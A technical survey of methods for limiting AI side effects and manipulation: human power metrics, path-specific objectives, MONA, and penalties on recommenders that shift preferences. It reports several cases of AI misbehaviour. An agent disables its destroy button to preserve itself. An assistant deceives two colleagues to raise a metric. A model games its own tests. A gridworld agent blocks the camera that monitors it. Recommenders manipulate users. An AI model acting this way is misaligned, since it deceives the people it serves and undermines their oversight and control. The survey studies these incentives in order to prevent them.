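|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates are close to the targets. In the first game, a 10% target halved the violations, and the reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a drop smaller than the spread of 7 or 8 points in each figure. In the second game, the same target reduced the reward by about a quarter.

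The results show that fairly weak judges can restrain a stronger model when the harm is visible in the text. They are less informative about hidden effects. Sonnet 4.5 was both the agent and the model that applied the violation labels in these runs, so a manipulative choice it didn't recognize as manipulation would not have counted as a violation. The same labels determined the baseline, so the agent always had an option that was safe by the test's standard, whereas an office assistant has no option marked as safe.

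### Harm that no judge notices

Overman and Bayati also calculate how large λ has to be. Let B be the largest amount by which any option's usefulness exceeds the baseline's, and let κ be the smallest penalty Δ among all harmful options. Setting λ to B/κ is enough to exclude every harmful option, because each one then loses at least as much through the penalty as it gains in usefulness. In the worst case, when the most useful option is also the harmful option with the smallest Δ, no smaller λ is enough.

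If B is 6 and the judges' scores for a harmful option always differ from the baseline by at least 3 points in total, a λ of 2 is enough. If the smallest difference is 0.1, λ may have to be 60, which also rules out nearly every useful action. If the difference is zero, no λ is large enough. This is the same as AUP's zero-penalty result, with the judges in place of the observation features. Errors in the scores can reduce κ by up to twice their total size, which increases the λ required.

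Raising λ can even make the assistant prefer a harm that no judge notices. Suppose doing nothing is worth 3 to the assistant, an honest summary 8 and a misleading one 7. The judges read only the summaries. They give the misleading summary the same scores as doing nothing, but their scores for the honest one differ from that baseline by 2 points because it mentions an awkward complaint. At λ = 0 the assistant sends the honest summary. Once earlier violations have pushed λ above 0.5, it sends the misleading one. Each time somebody discovers the harm, λ rises and the penalty on the honest summary grows, so the assistant never gets back to its target. The proof assumes that every option except the baseline has a penalty above zero, which excludes this case.

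The remedy is to give the judges more to read, in this case the supplier's original complaint. They also have to consider what the agent could do later, because their scores, unlike Q-values, don't include it automatically. Delegating approvals to the assistant may look harmless to an honesty judge and a fairness judge, and neither score would reflect the leverage the assistant gains. And because the penalty still uses an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for being more honest when it gives a frank warning that the honesty judge scores above silence.

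The controller also has to observe the loss. Overman and Bayati show that it can tolerate delays. If reports arrive up to 50 steps late, the limit on the average loss over T steps rises by at most 50/T, which is half a percentage point when T is 10,000. Random errors that average out to zero have little effect in the long run. But Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable reports may be scarce in practice, and that a method for controlling long-run rates is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

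Unnoticed harms all bias the loss in the same direction, unlike random errors. If people discover only half of the violations, a controller with a 10% target settles at a true violation rate of about 20%. If they discover none, the controller treats every step as harmless and keeps lowering λ.

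## Measuring what other people can still achieve

Suppose a tall robot finishes cooking and puts the salt on the top shelf. Its AUP penalty barely changes because it can still get the salt, but the next cook is short and has to fetch a stool. Defining the auxiliary rewards on a world model doesn't help, because they still measure what the *robot* could achieve. The alternative is to measure what other people can achieve after the agent acts. Turner discussed this idea informally in 2019, and other researchers have since built several methods on it.

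### A bonus for leaving others well placed

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the bonus that Klassen and colleagues later extended to people who see only part of a kitchen. When the agent finishes, its bonus depends on V(s), the return the next person can expect, and P(V) is the probability it gives to each value function that person might have. If s₀ is the starting state and s′ the final one, the bonus can take any of these forms:

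$$F_{\text{average}}=\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')\qquad F_{\text{worst}}=\min_V V(s')\qquad F_{\text{capped}}=\sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

Only the capped form gives no reward for help.

The choice between them affects what the agent does. In one gridworld, six agents enter one at a time from different sides, and each wants to play with a doll. With no bonus, the first agent takes the doll with it when it leaves. If the bonus uses the average, the agent leaves the doll near the majority. If it uses the worst case, the agent leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it uses the capped form, the agent puts the doll back where it was, because any other place would be worse for one of the six.

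The researchers also ran four tests in a kitchen. They compared their average bonus with a bonus for the agent's *own* future tasks, adapted from the 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues. The table gives the extra steps for the agent and for the next cook:

| Bonus | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / can't finish | 0 / can't finish | 0 / can't finish | 0 / 0 |
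| Agent's own future tasks | 1 / 0 | 1 / can't finish | 1 / 1 | 1 / −2 |
| Next cook's tasks | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −2 |

In the salad test, the agent only has to close the fridge to keep the food from spoiling. Both bonuses work because the agent would want fresh food itself. In the peanut test, the next cook has an allergy and the agent doesn't. An agent that considers its own future tasks wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step, but doesn't take the two steps needed to disinfect it. The salt test is the top-shelf case. In the cookie test, the agent uses one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

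How much the agent gives up for others depends on the weight of the bonus. In a 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues had two agents work in a factory at the same time. Each had to make a box, and there was only one key. When the first agent ignored the other, it left with the key, and it lost 24 points while the other lost 123. If it returned the key, it lost one more point but reduced the other agent's loss by 90, so any weight above 1/90 made it return the key.

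More weight isn't always better. When the agents took turns, a high weight made the first agent haul extra wood to the factory for the second, which lowered their average reward. In another test, the agent gave up 50 points to fence off a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever somebody walked through it. The fence forced a third agent to take a longer route.

These results show that the bonus works when the agent knows other people's value functions at least roughly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain realistic value functions. They also acknowledge that different people's returns may be on very different scales. If Anna's rewards run into the thousands and Ben's only reach ten, an agent that maximizes the average will mostly protect Anna.

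### Counting the goals that a plan rules out

One way to avoid the problem of scales is to count goals instead of adding up rewards. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) say that a plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could reach some goal before the plan but not after it. A plan's score is the number of such goals, weighted if some are more important or more likely than others.

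The main example is a robot truck driving to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't cross oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. It can clean up to three cells, and a plan that cleans the right ones scores 1.

The raccoon can then still reach the fountain, but not by its old route. Klassen and colleagues therefore also define a *policy side effect*, which occurs when another agent's existing plan no longer works. The truck's better plan scores 2 on this measure. They wanted to save others the effort of replanning, but the definition also better describes what happens to someone with an outdated belief. A person who doesn't know that the dishes have moved will follow the old plan, whether or not a better one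 exists.

The researchers tested planners on 12 small problems. Ordinary planning put at least one goal out of reach in five of them. A planner that protected goals blocked only one goal, in the truck problem. Protecting goals raised planning times from about half a second to between 14 and 97 seconds.

They also tried a planner that changed as few facts as possible. In the truck problem, it cut unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In a floor-tile puzzle, it made two unrequested changes instead of six, but it ruled out a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. This supports AUP's idea that lost options matter more than the number of things that change, though here the options belong to someone other than the agent.

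Both definitions treat a goal as either reachable or unreachable. If the robot hides Ben's car keys and his chance of catching a train falls from 100% to 50%, the goal is still reachable, so the score doesn't change.

### Human power in bits

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, developed a human power metric that uses probabilities instead. They introduced it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they revised the theory and derived most of the formulas from axioms.

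A goal g is a set of states that a person might want, such as all the states in which Ben is at the station. The agent doesn't try to guess which goal Ben actually has. For each possible goal, it estimates Ben's *goal-attainment capability*:

$$C^{g}_h(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended outside } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^{g}_h(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

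Here h is the person, s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor. The average assumes that Ben acts the way a model of human behavior predicts for someone with that goal, including mistakes. C is therefore the discounted probability that he will reach the goal if he tries. C lies between 0 and 1, so it avoids the problem of scales.

The person's individual power combines these capabilities over all possible goals:

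$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C^{g}_h(s)^{\zeta}$$

Suppose ζ is 2 and there is no discounting. Ben is at home, and his three possible goals are to be at home, at the pharmacy or at the station. He has already achieved the first. For the other two he needs his car keys, which he knows are in the hall drawer, so he is sure to reach either place. His power is log₂(1 + 1 + 1) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

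The robot then tidies the keys away. Ben finds the drawer empty and has time to search only one of two other places, so both of his chances fall to one half. His power is now log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. He has lost one bit, although the robot destroyed nothing. AUP would give almost no penalty, because the robot can fetch the keys at any time.

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. The axioms require it to be above 1, so that a person who can choose between two guaranteed outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham favor 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If a person can choose freely among k outcomes, their power is log₂ k. If the k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, each capability is 1/k and the power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2.

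Two more formulas add up power over people and over time:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}\qquad L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right],\quad D=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_r^{k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

P is everyone's power at one moment, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those who have least. Suppose ξ is 1 and Anna also has 1.58 bits. Before the robot moves the keys, the sum is 1/3 + 1/3, so P is about 0.58. Afterwards it is 1/3 + 2/3, so P is 0. No gain for Anna could make up for Ben's loss, because Ben's term alone is now as large as the whole sum was before.

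L does the same for all future moments. D adds up the lack of power from time t onward, with a discount factor γ_r. The parameters η and ρ set the penalties for uneven power over time and for uncertainty about the future. The agent then chooses *softly*, so it is more likely, but not certain, to take actions that lead to a higher L. Heitzig and Potham chose this because the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and an agent that fully maximized it could badly damage them.

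This makes human power an objective rather than a penalty. The 2026 paper also suggests using it as a limit on another task, so that the agent may take only actions that don't reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This would come closest to the purpose of AUP, with the advantage that the mail assistant could tell the manager about an overlooked deadline without being penalized for the improvement.

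### Why the metric needs a model of people

If Ben had watched the robot move the keys, he would have walked straight to them, and the metric would have stayed at 1.58 bits. It can distinguish these two cases only because it predicts what Ben will do given what he knows.

An older measure of a person's options, which researchers call *empowerment*, doesn't make this distinction. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that result, meaning the largest amount of information about the outcome that the choice of action could carry:

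$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{\pi_h}\,\mathbb{I}(a_h;s')$$

Here 𝕀 is the mutual information between the action and the outcome, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions. One sequence of movements would take Ben to the keys and then to the station, and another would take him to the pharmacy. He could perform either sequence whether or not he knows where the keys are, so his empowerment is log₂ 3 in both cases.

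Heitzig and Potham prove that I is at least as large as empowerment for a perfectly rational person making a single choice, when ζ is 1 and there is one goal per outcome. This may not hold when people make mistakes, because mistakes lower I but don't change empowerment.

In the 2025 version's simple model of behavior, a person acts from habit with some probability and otherwise chooses the action that seems best to them, with some random error. Which action seems best depends on what they expect other people to do, and these expectations include social norms. If most people expect others to drive on the right, the agent should drive on the right too, because collisions would reduce everyone's power.

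For every goal, the agent estimates how successful the person expects to be, which guides the person's behavior, and how successful they will be, which determines their power. A false belief can make these estimates differ, so a belief can change the metric even if nobody mentions it.

This works only if the model represents what people know. In the 2026 theory, behavior depends on the state, so the state has to include whether Ben saw the robot move the keys. A supplement to the 2025 paper instead gives each person a memory of past observations, but it calculates Ben's chances by averaging over the states consistent with his memory, not over those the robot considers likely. Ben's memory is the same whether or not the robot has secretly moved the keys, so his calculated power falls only when he opens the empty drawer. The long-term total can still reflect the loss earlier if the robot predicts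 that he will open the drawer. The value function V(h,s) from the kitchen experiments depends on both the person's history and the actual state, so it avoids this delay.

The metric therefore requires much that AUP was designed to do without. It requires a good model of how people would behave for each goal they might have, though not knowledge of which goals they actually have. Somebody also has to choose the list of possible goals. If the list contains ten versions of "at the pharmacy" and one of "at the station", Ben's power depends mostly on whether he can get to the pharmacy. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but wrong model that overestimates people's abilities. An assistant with such a model would assume that the manager will notice the missing deadline.

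### How such an agent would treat people

The formulas predict some attractive behavior, such as limiting how many options an agent offers people so that they make fewer mistakes. An agent that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but under the power metric the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably people pick the option they want. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options.

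The agent also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants one of two things done and gives the wrong order 10% of the time, with γ_h at 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, the person's capability for each goal is about 0.89. If it asks once, the capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because of the delay and the chance of a mistaken answer.

The predictions about shutdown are less comforting, because an agent that makes people more powerful reduces their power if it stops working. Heitzig and Potham analyze an agent that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons, and find that in most cases it would leave the pause button on and disable the destroy button. In a numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it. The agent disables the destroy button unless destruction is very unlikely. It leaves the pause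 button on only if the chance that the person will press it at any given step is below about 1 in 11, and this threshold falls as people depend more on the agent. This metric can therefore encourage an agent to protect itself, which AUP's absolute value discourages.

The agent may also withhold dangerous options. In the 2025 paper's example, it can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. With typical settings, it would hand over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is less than about one in a million. Most people would approve in this case, but the same reasoning could justify withholding many less dangerous options from adults who understand the risks.

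### When a false belief raises the metric

The metric counts false beliefs as harmful only when they make people less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which false beliefs help. Suppose two colleagues each need money from a shared budget for a project, and can either share the money or grab it. If both share, each project succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one grabs, that colleague's project is certain to succeed and the other's succeeds with probability 1/3. If both grab, each project succeeds with probability 1/6.

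Each person does better by grabbing if they expect the other to share (1 versus 3/4), and by sharing if they expect the other to grab (1/3 versus 1/6). If their expectations are correct, one grabs and the other shares. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is then −log₂(1 + 9), or about −3.3 bits.

If the mail assistant convinces each of them that the other is about to grab the money, both will share. P rises to about −1.8 bits, so the assistant gains 1.5 bits by deceiving both people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and say it isn't clear whether such behavior is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power. Their view is generous to the assistant and leaves out what happens to trust when the two people tell each other what it said.

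They also suggest fixing this by adding a penalty on the difference between what people expect of each other and what those people will actually do. This would discourage the lie in the example, but it would cover only beliefs about other people's behavior. It also means scoring beliefs directly, as well as through their effects on power.

### Which hidden influence the metric registers

The metric handles beliefs and information channels much better than AUP does, at least if its model of people is good. A filter that hides the auditor's messages reduces the auditor's chance of stopping a false invoice, while one that hides a newsletter hardly affects what anyone can achieve. AUP could barely distinguish these filters. The metric also doesn't automatically assign zero penalty to doing nothing, so the assistant scores worse by staying silent about a warning than by passing it on. A deception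 that never affects what anyone can achieve still receives no penalty.

Effects out of view also count if the agent can predict them. When the hallway robot floods the flat below, the neighbors lose many of their options, even though the robot's camera never picks up any sign of the flood. Later effects still count for less. Suppose one person has a steady 1 bit of power, γ_r is 0.95 and the other parameters are 1. Permanently losing that bit lowers L by 1 if the loss starts now, but by less than 0.01 if it starts in 100 steps.

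The metric handles leverage worst, because it measures what people lose and not what the agent gains. If the finance director gets more done by letting the assistant approve purchases, both human power and the assistant's leverage rise. In a similar example from the 2025 paper, a robot opens boxes of switches that each control some part of the world. It hands over the switches with labels that people can read and keeps the rest, which is most of them. The robot ends up with more control than the person, although it was only trying to help. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too.

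One proposal for limiting dependence is for designers to make the agent plan as if it might break down at any step, or even turn into an agent that minimizes human power. Making itself indispensable would then look like a disadvantage, because the plan would include a future in which the director has to manage without it.

Heitzig and Potham also say that they have not studied people's ability to influence *other people's* power, which is a large part of institutional leverage. A committee is one case where the standard formula can fall short. Suppose 101 members decide by majority between two options, and the others vote at random. Each member gets their preferred option with probability 0.54. If an assistant takes over the decision and ignores their wishes, that probability falls to 0.50, and each member loses about 0.2 bits. The committee as a whole could previously guarantee either option,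 so by the same formula it loses 2 bits. A footnote in the 2026 paper suggests also measuring the power of groups, which would capture this larger loss.

### Tests so far

The only experiment with the metric itself is in the 2025 paper. A person in a small gridworld stood behind a locked door that they couldn't open, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. The robot received reward only for human power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without any guess about what the person wants. But the robot could see the whole board and nobody had a false belief, so the test provides no evidence about hidden influence. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, which are planned for a companion paper.

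*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the older idea of empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. The assistant learns to complete text only for as long as another language model can predict the continuation, so it writes the routine parts and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. This method is practical because it needs only records of what people wrote. But predictability is a very rough proxy for what somebody can still achieve, since even a misleading summary can be predictable.

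*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows why it matters whose power the agent counts. In its gridworlds, an assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues a separate goal. Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment sometimes blocked the bystander, even after the bystander repeatedly tried to get past. When the researchers let such an assistant freeze the bystander, the rate of disempowerment unexpectedly fell, but it was still 27%. The assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so the calculation didn't account for the bystander's goal.

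## Protecting chosen hidden variables

A human power metric is meant to cover every goal that people might have. Designers with a narrower worry can name one hidden variable, such as a reader's political views, and protect only that. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate state* if it is hard to score and easy to manipulate. Political views fit both conditions, since it may be unethical to specify for a recommender which views its users should hold, and a recommender that gains from changing them may well succeed. Other states are hard to score for more mundane reasons. For example, the law may forbid rewarding a trading program for moving a market price.

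Farquhar and colleagues remove an agent's incentive to change delicate state instead of penalizing the change. This requires a way to identify the incentive.

### Finding the motive in a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem, with arrows showing which variables affect which. It has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (what it tries to maximize) and other relevant variables. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for a content recommender in *Agent Incentives*. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the reader's current opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. A fourth runs from the reader's original opinions to the current ones.

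An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it can change its utility by way of X. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d}\mid o\right]\neq\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid o\right]$$

Here o is what the agent observes before it decides. U is its utility, and U with the subscript X_d is the utility it would get if it kept its actual decision but X turned out as if the agent had chosen d.

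Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The reader's current opinions lie on such a chain, so the recommender may gain by making readers more emotional if that makes their clicks easier to predict. The reader's original opinions are not on such a chain, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

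Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined incentives only by whether an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that a chess program would then always count as having an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The newer definition includes only variables that the agent can affect.

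The diagram shows where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. It also leaves out side effects. Suppose the only effect of the mail assistant's misleading summary is to change a manager's vote on a committee that keeps no minutes. The assistant has no incentive to influence that vote, because the vote never affects the inbox.

### Scoring an action as if the reader had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by changing how they score actions. Let Z be the delicate state over time. Z_a is the course it takes after action a, and Z_ā is the course it would take under some default behavior. The *path-specific objective* replaces one with the other:

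$$\text{ordinary score}=\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,Z_a)\right]\qquad\text{path-specific score}=\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

An action then gets credit for everything it achieves except by changing Z. In the recommender's diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrow from the posts to the reader's opinions.

Suppose a recommender will show a calm reader 11 posts. Each post is either about gardening or designed to outrage. A calm reader clicks on gardening posts with probability 0.6 and on outrage posts with probability 0.4. A single outrage post makes the reader permanently angry, and an angry reader clicks on outrage posts with probability 0.9. After the first post, the recommender always shows gardening posts if the reader is calm and outrage posts if the reader is angry. The default is to show only gardening posts, which would keep the reader calm.

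| First post | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.6 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.6 | 0.6 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.6 |
| Outrage | 0.4 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.4 | 0.4 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.4 |

An ordinary recommender shows an outrage post first because an angry reader clicks more later. The path-specific objective counts later clicks as if the reader were calm, whatever the first post was, so starting with outrage only lowers the total by 0.2 clicks.

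The agent can still respond to changes in delicate state that it had no motive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes the person in. If the person's position is delicate state, the agent takes the long path. The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. Sometimes a random action pushed the person into the river, and the agent then took the short path because it was clear.

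### A simulated recommender

For a larger test, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program draws some users, and the recommender picks an article type for each. Users click with a probability equal to their interest in that type. A click makes that type of user more loyal, so the program draws it more often. Users also become more interested in whichever type they are shown, whether or not they click.

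The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict users' interests. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful ones replace the least successful. This selection creates the bad incentive, because a recommender does better if its users have become predictable. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate state and their loyalty as fair game, on the view that a site may earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score used for selection, and calculated it as if interests had followed a default course. They tried three defaults:

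- interests stay as they were at the start;
- interests change as they would under a recommender that picks articles at random;
- each user's favorite topic becomes slightly more of a favorite at each step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions, all three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the random recommender did slightly better than the others. Predictions were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed just as fast, and training took less than 15% longer. An older remedy, which keeps moving recommenders to different groups of users, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift later.

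None of the defaults stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it shows them the same topic more often. The researchers wrote these rules into the simulation, so the experiment gives little evidence of how fast real people's interests drift. But it shows that removing an incentive for influence can leave much of the influence in place.

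### Influence without a motive

Raising the probability that calm readers click on outrage posts to 0.7 in the gardening example has the same effect. An outrage post is then the better choice even for a reader who stays calm, so the path-specific score is 7.7 if the recommender starts with outrage and 7.6 if it starts with gardening. The recommender shows outrage and the reader becomes angry, but the objective doesn't penalize this. A penalty above 3.1 for making the reader angry would keep the recommender on gardening, because outrage throughout gets 9.7 actual clicks and gardening throughout gets 6.6.

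The path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many sides. They also say that nobody knows how to prove stability, and that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to radicalize them.

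Evidence on stability is mixed. The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues supports it for political views, because even deliberate hidden persuasion barely changed them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. A reader who clicks on everything ends up at a weighted average of their original opinion and the recommended one. If they started at −1, the site recommends +1 and the original opinion has a weight of 0.4, they end up at 0.2. A reader who gradually uses the site less drifts back to −1. This return is encouraging, but it depends on readers using the site less, and someone with a false belief about a deadline has no reason to do that.

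People's attitudes to AI look less stable. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), seemingly superficial choices about an AI's personality can lead users to see it as a friend instead of a tool, and to want more AI companionship. Developers usually train on preferences that users express in single interactions, which is when a relationship-seeking AI appeals most. They could therefore cause these changes without intending them or including them in any objective.

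With the manager's belief as delicate state, the path-specific objective gives the mail assistant no credit for gains that come through that belief. If a manager who doesn't know about the deadline sends fewer messages, the inbox empties sooner because of the false belief, so the assistant gets no credit for it. But if a summary without the deadline is simply quicker to write, that gain doesn't depend on what the manager believes, and the objective still counts it.

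### What designers need to know

Somebody has to name the delicate variable and draw the arrows in the causal diagram. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding which variables count as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and it resembles choosing the variables for an impact measure. A variable that nobody thought of gets no protection. The theory is also easier to apply to one decision than to many agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) noted that work on incentives had been limited to one agent making one decision, and proposed diagrams for several agents. The basic tool remains in use, and Friedl and colleagues used it in 2026 to formalize the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

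Designers also have to estimate how people would behave in situations that can't occur. The path-specific score for an outrage post depends on how often a reader would click if they had seen the post but were in the mood they would have been in without it. For effects that last more than one step, experiments usually can't provide this, even with unlimited data. Suppose an outrage post keeps the reader on the site longer. The extra time leads directly to more clicks, which should count, but it also makes the reader angrier, which leads to clicks that shouldn't count. To separate the two effects, the same reader would have to stay longer as far as the direct clicks are concerned but not as far as mood is concerned. A simulation can do this, so designers need either a good simulator or further assumptions.

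Partial observability makes this harder. A recommender might observe a reader's profile, compiled from past clicks, but not the reader's mood. If designers hold only the profile at its default, outrage posts still change the mood and the mood produces clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to influence the reader's mood. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues explain that the objective must also cut the paths through the unobserved parts of delicate state. The agent can't compute such a score from what it observes, and the designers can do so only if they know the hidden part. So the method can protect a belief that the assistant never sees, provided that someone else has a good model of it.

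### Removing every later motive

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to name a variable to protect by training an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, so the agent gains nothing from what its action makes possible later. An overseer supplies foresight by adding a reward for steps that look useful for the future. This added reward must not depend on the action's actual outcome, or the agent would again benefit from arranging that outcome. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive on the current state and reward, but not on any later ones.

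In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did much better on unseen, high-quality tests. In a gridworld, an ordinary agent learned to block the camera that monitored it so it could collect a reward twice, and the MONA agent didn't.

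MONA doesn't prevent manipulation that works in a single step. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, so a misleading summary would help it if the overseer read only the summary. An agent trained with MONA may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

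A short horizon can even encourage influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but loses the reader's trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not.

### Penalizing shifts in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose penalizing the influence itself. This requires predicting, before anyone uses a recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

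The researchers start with records of what a recommender showed and what users picked. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs probabilities for the user's next preferences. Nobody can check these probabilities directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until its outputs, combined with the rule, predict what users picked. To test a new recommender, they use the network to predict a user's preferences, show the simulated user some items, draw a choice, add it to the history and repeat.

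The researchers then define "safe shifts", changes in preference that they trust not to be harmful. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the *natural shift*, the way preferences would move if a recommender picked items at random. The training objective adds up three kinds of engagement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

Each term measures how much value users would get from the items they chose. The first uses their preferences at the time (u_t), the second their initial preferences (u₀), and the third the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. All three terms counted equally, so the weights ν₁ and ν₂ were in effect 1. If a recommender makes people like things they would otherwise have disliked, the last two terms fall.

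Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. The users started close together, and in certain other regions of the circle they chose less randomly, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them there. The table shows total engagement as judged by each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
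|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, with penalty, trained on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove nearly all users' preferences to the same point, and users chose things they would earlier have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

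The bottom row matters most in practice, because there the recommender trained only on users simulated by the learned model. The model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it scored the manipulative one too high. For a long-term recommender trained on the model without a penalty, it estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures, but the true total was 3.36. Real people would be harder to model than these users, whose preferences followed fairly simple rules.

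This penalty also misses any change in preferences unrelated to the items people chose, because it measures a shift by how much more they like those items. If months of cooking videos changed a viewer's politics, the measured shift would be zero. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could use another measure of distance.

### Which shifts are acceptable

Both safe shifts have drawbacks. Protecting initial preferences would discourage a recommender from helping anyone discover a new interest. The natural shift allows for change, but the researchers wanted to capture how people's preferences would develop if they could see and digest everything available, and random recommendations are only a stand-in for that. Both choices will also penalize some harmless influence.

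Carroll and colleagues (2024) group this penalty with the path-specific objective because both judge actions by the preferences people would have had without the AI. They show that this standard can still reward harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate it if he became one. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so an assistant that serves those preferences pushes him into a life that makes him miserable.

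They compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is far too cautious. The most cautious allows the AI to act only if every version of the person, before or after any influence, would prefer that to the AI doing nothing. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. No action satisfies both versions of him, so the AI does nothing. The same numbers could describe a reluctant student who comes to love mathematics, and most people would want the AI to act in that case. The two cases have the same mathematical description, so somebody has to judge which change is legitimate.

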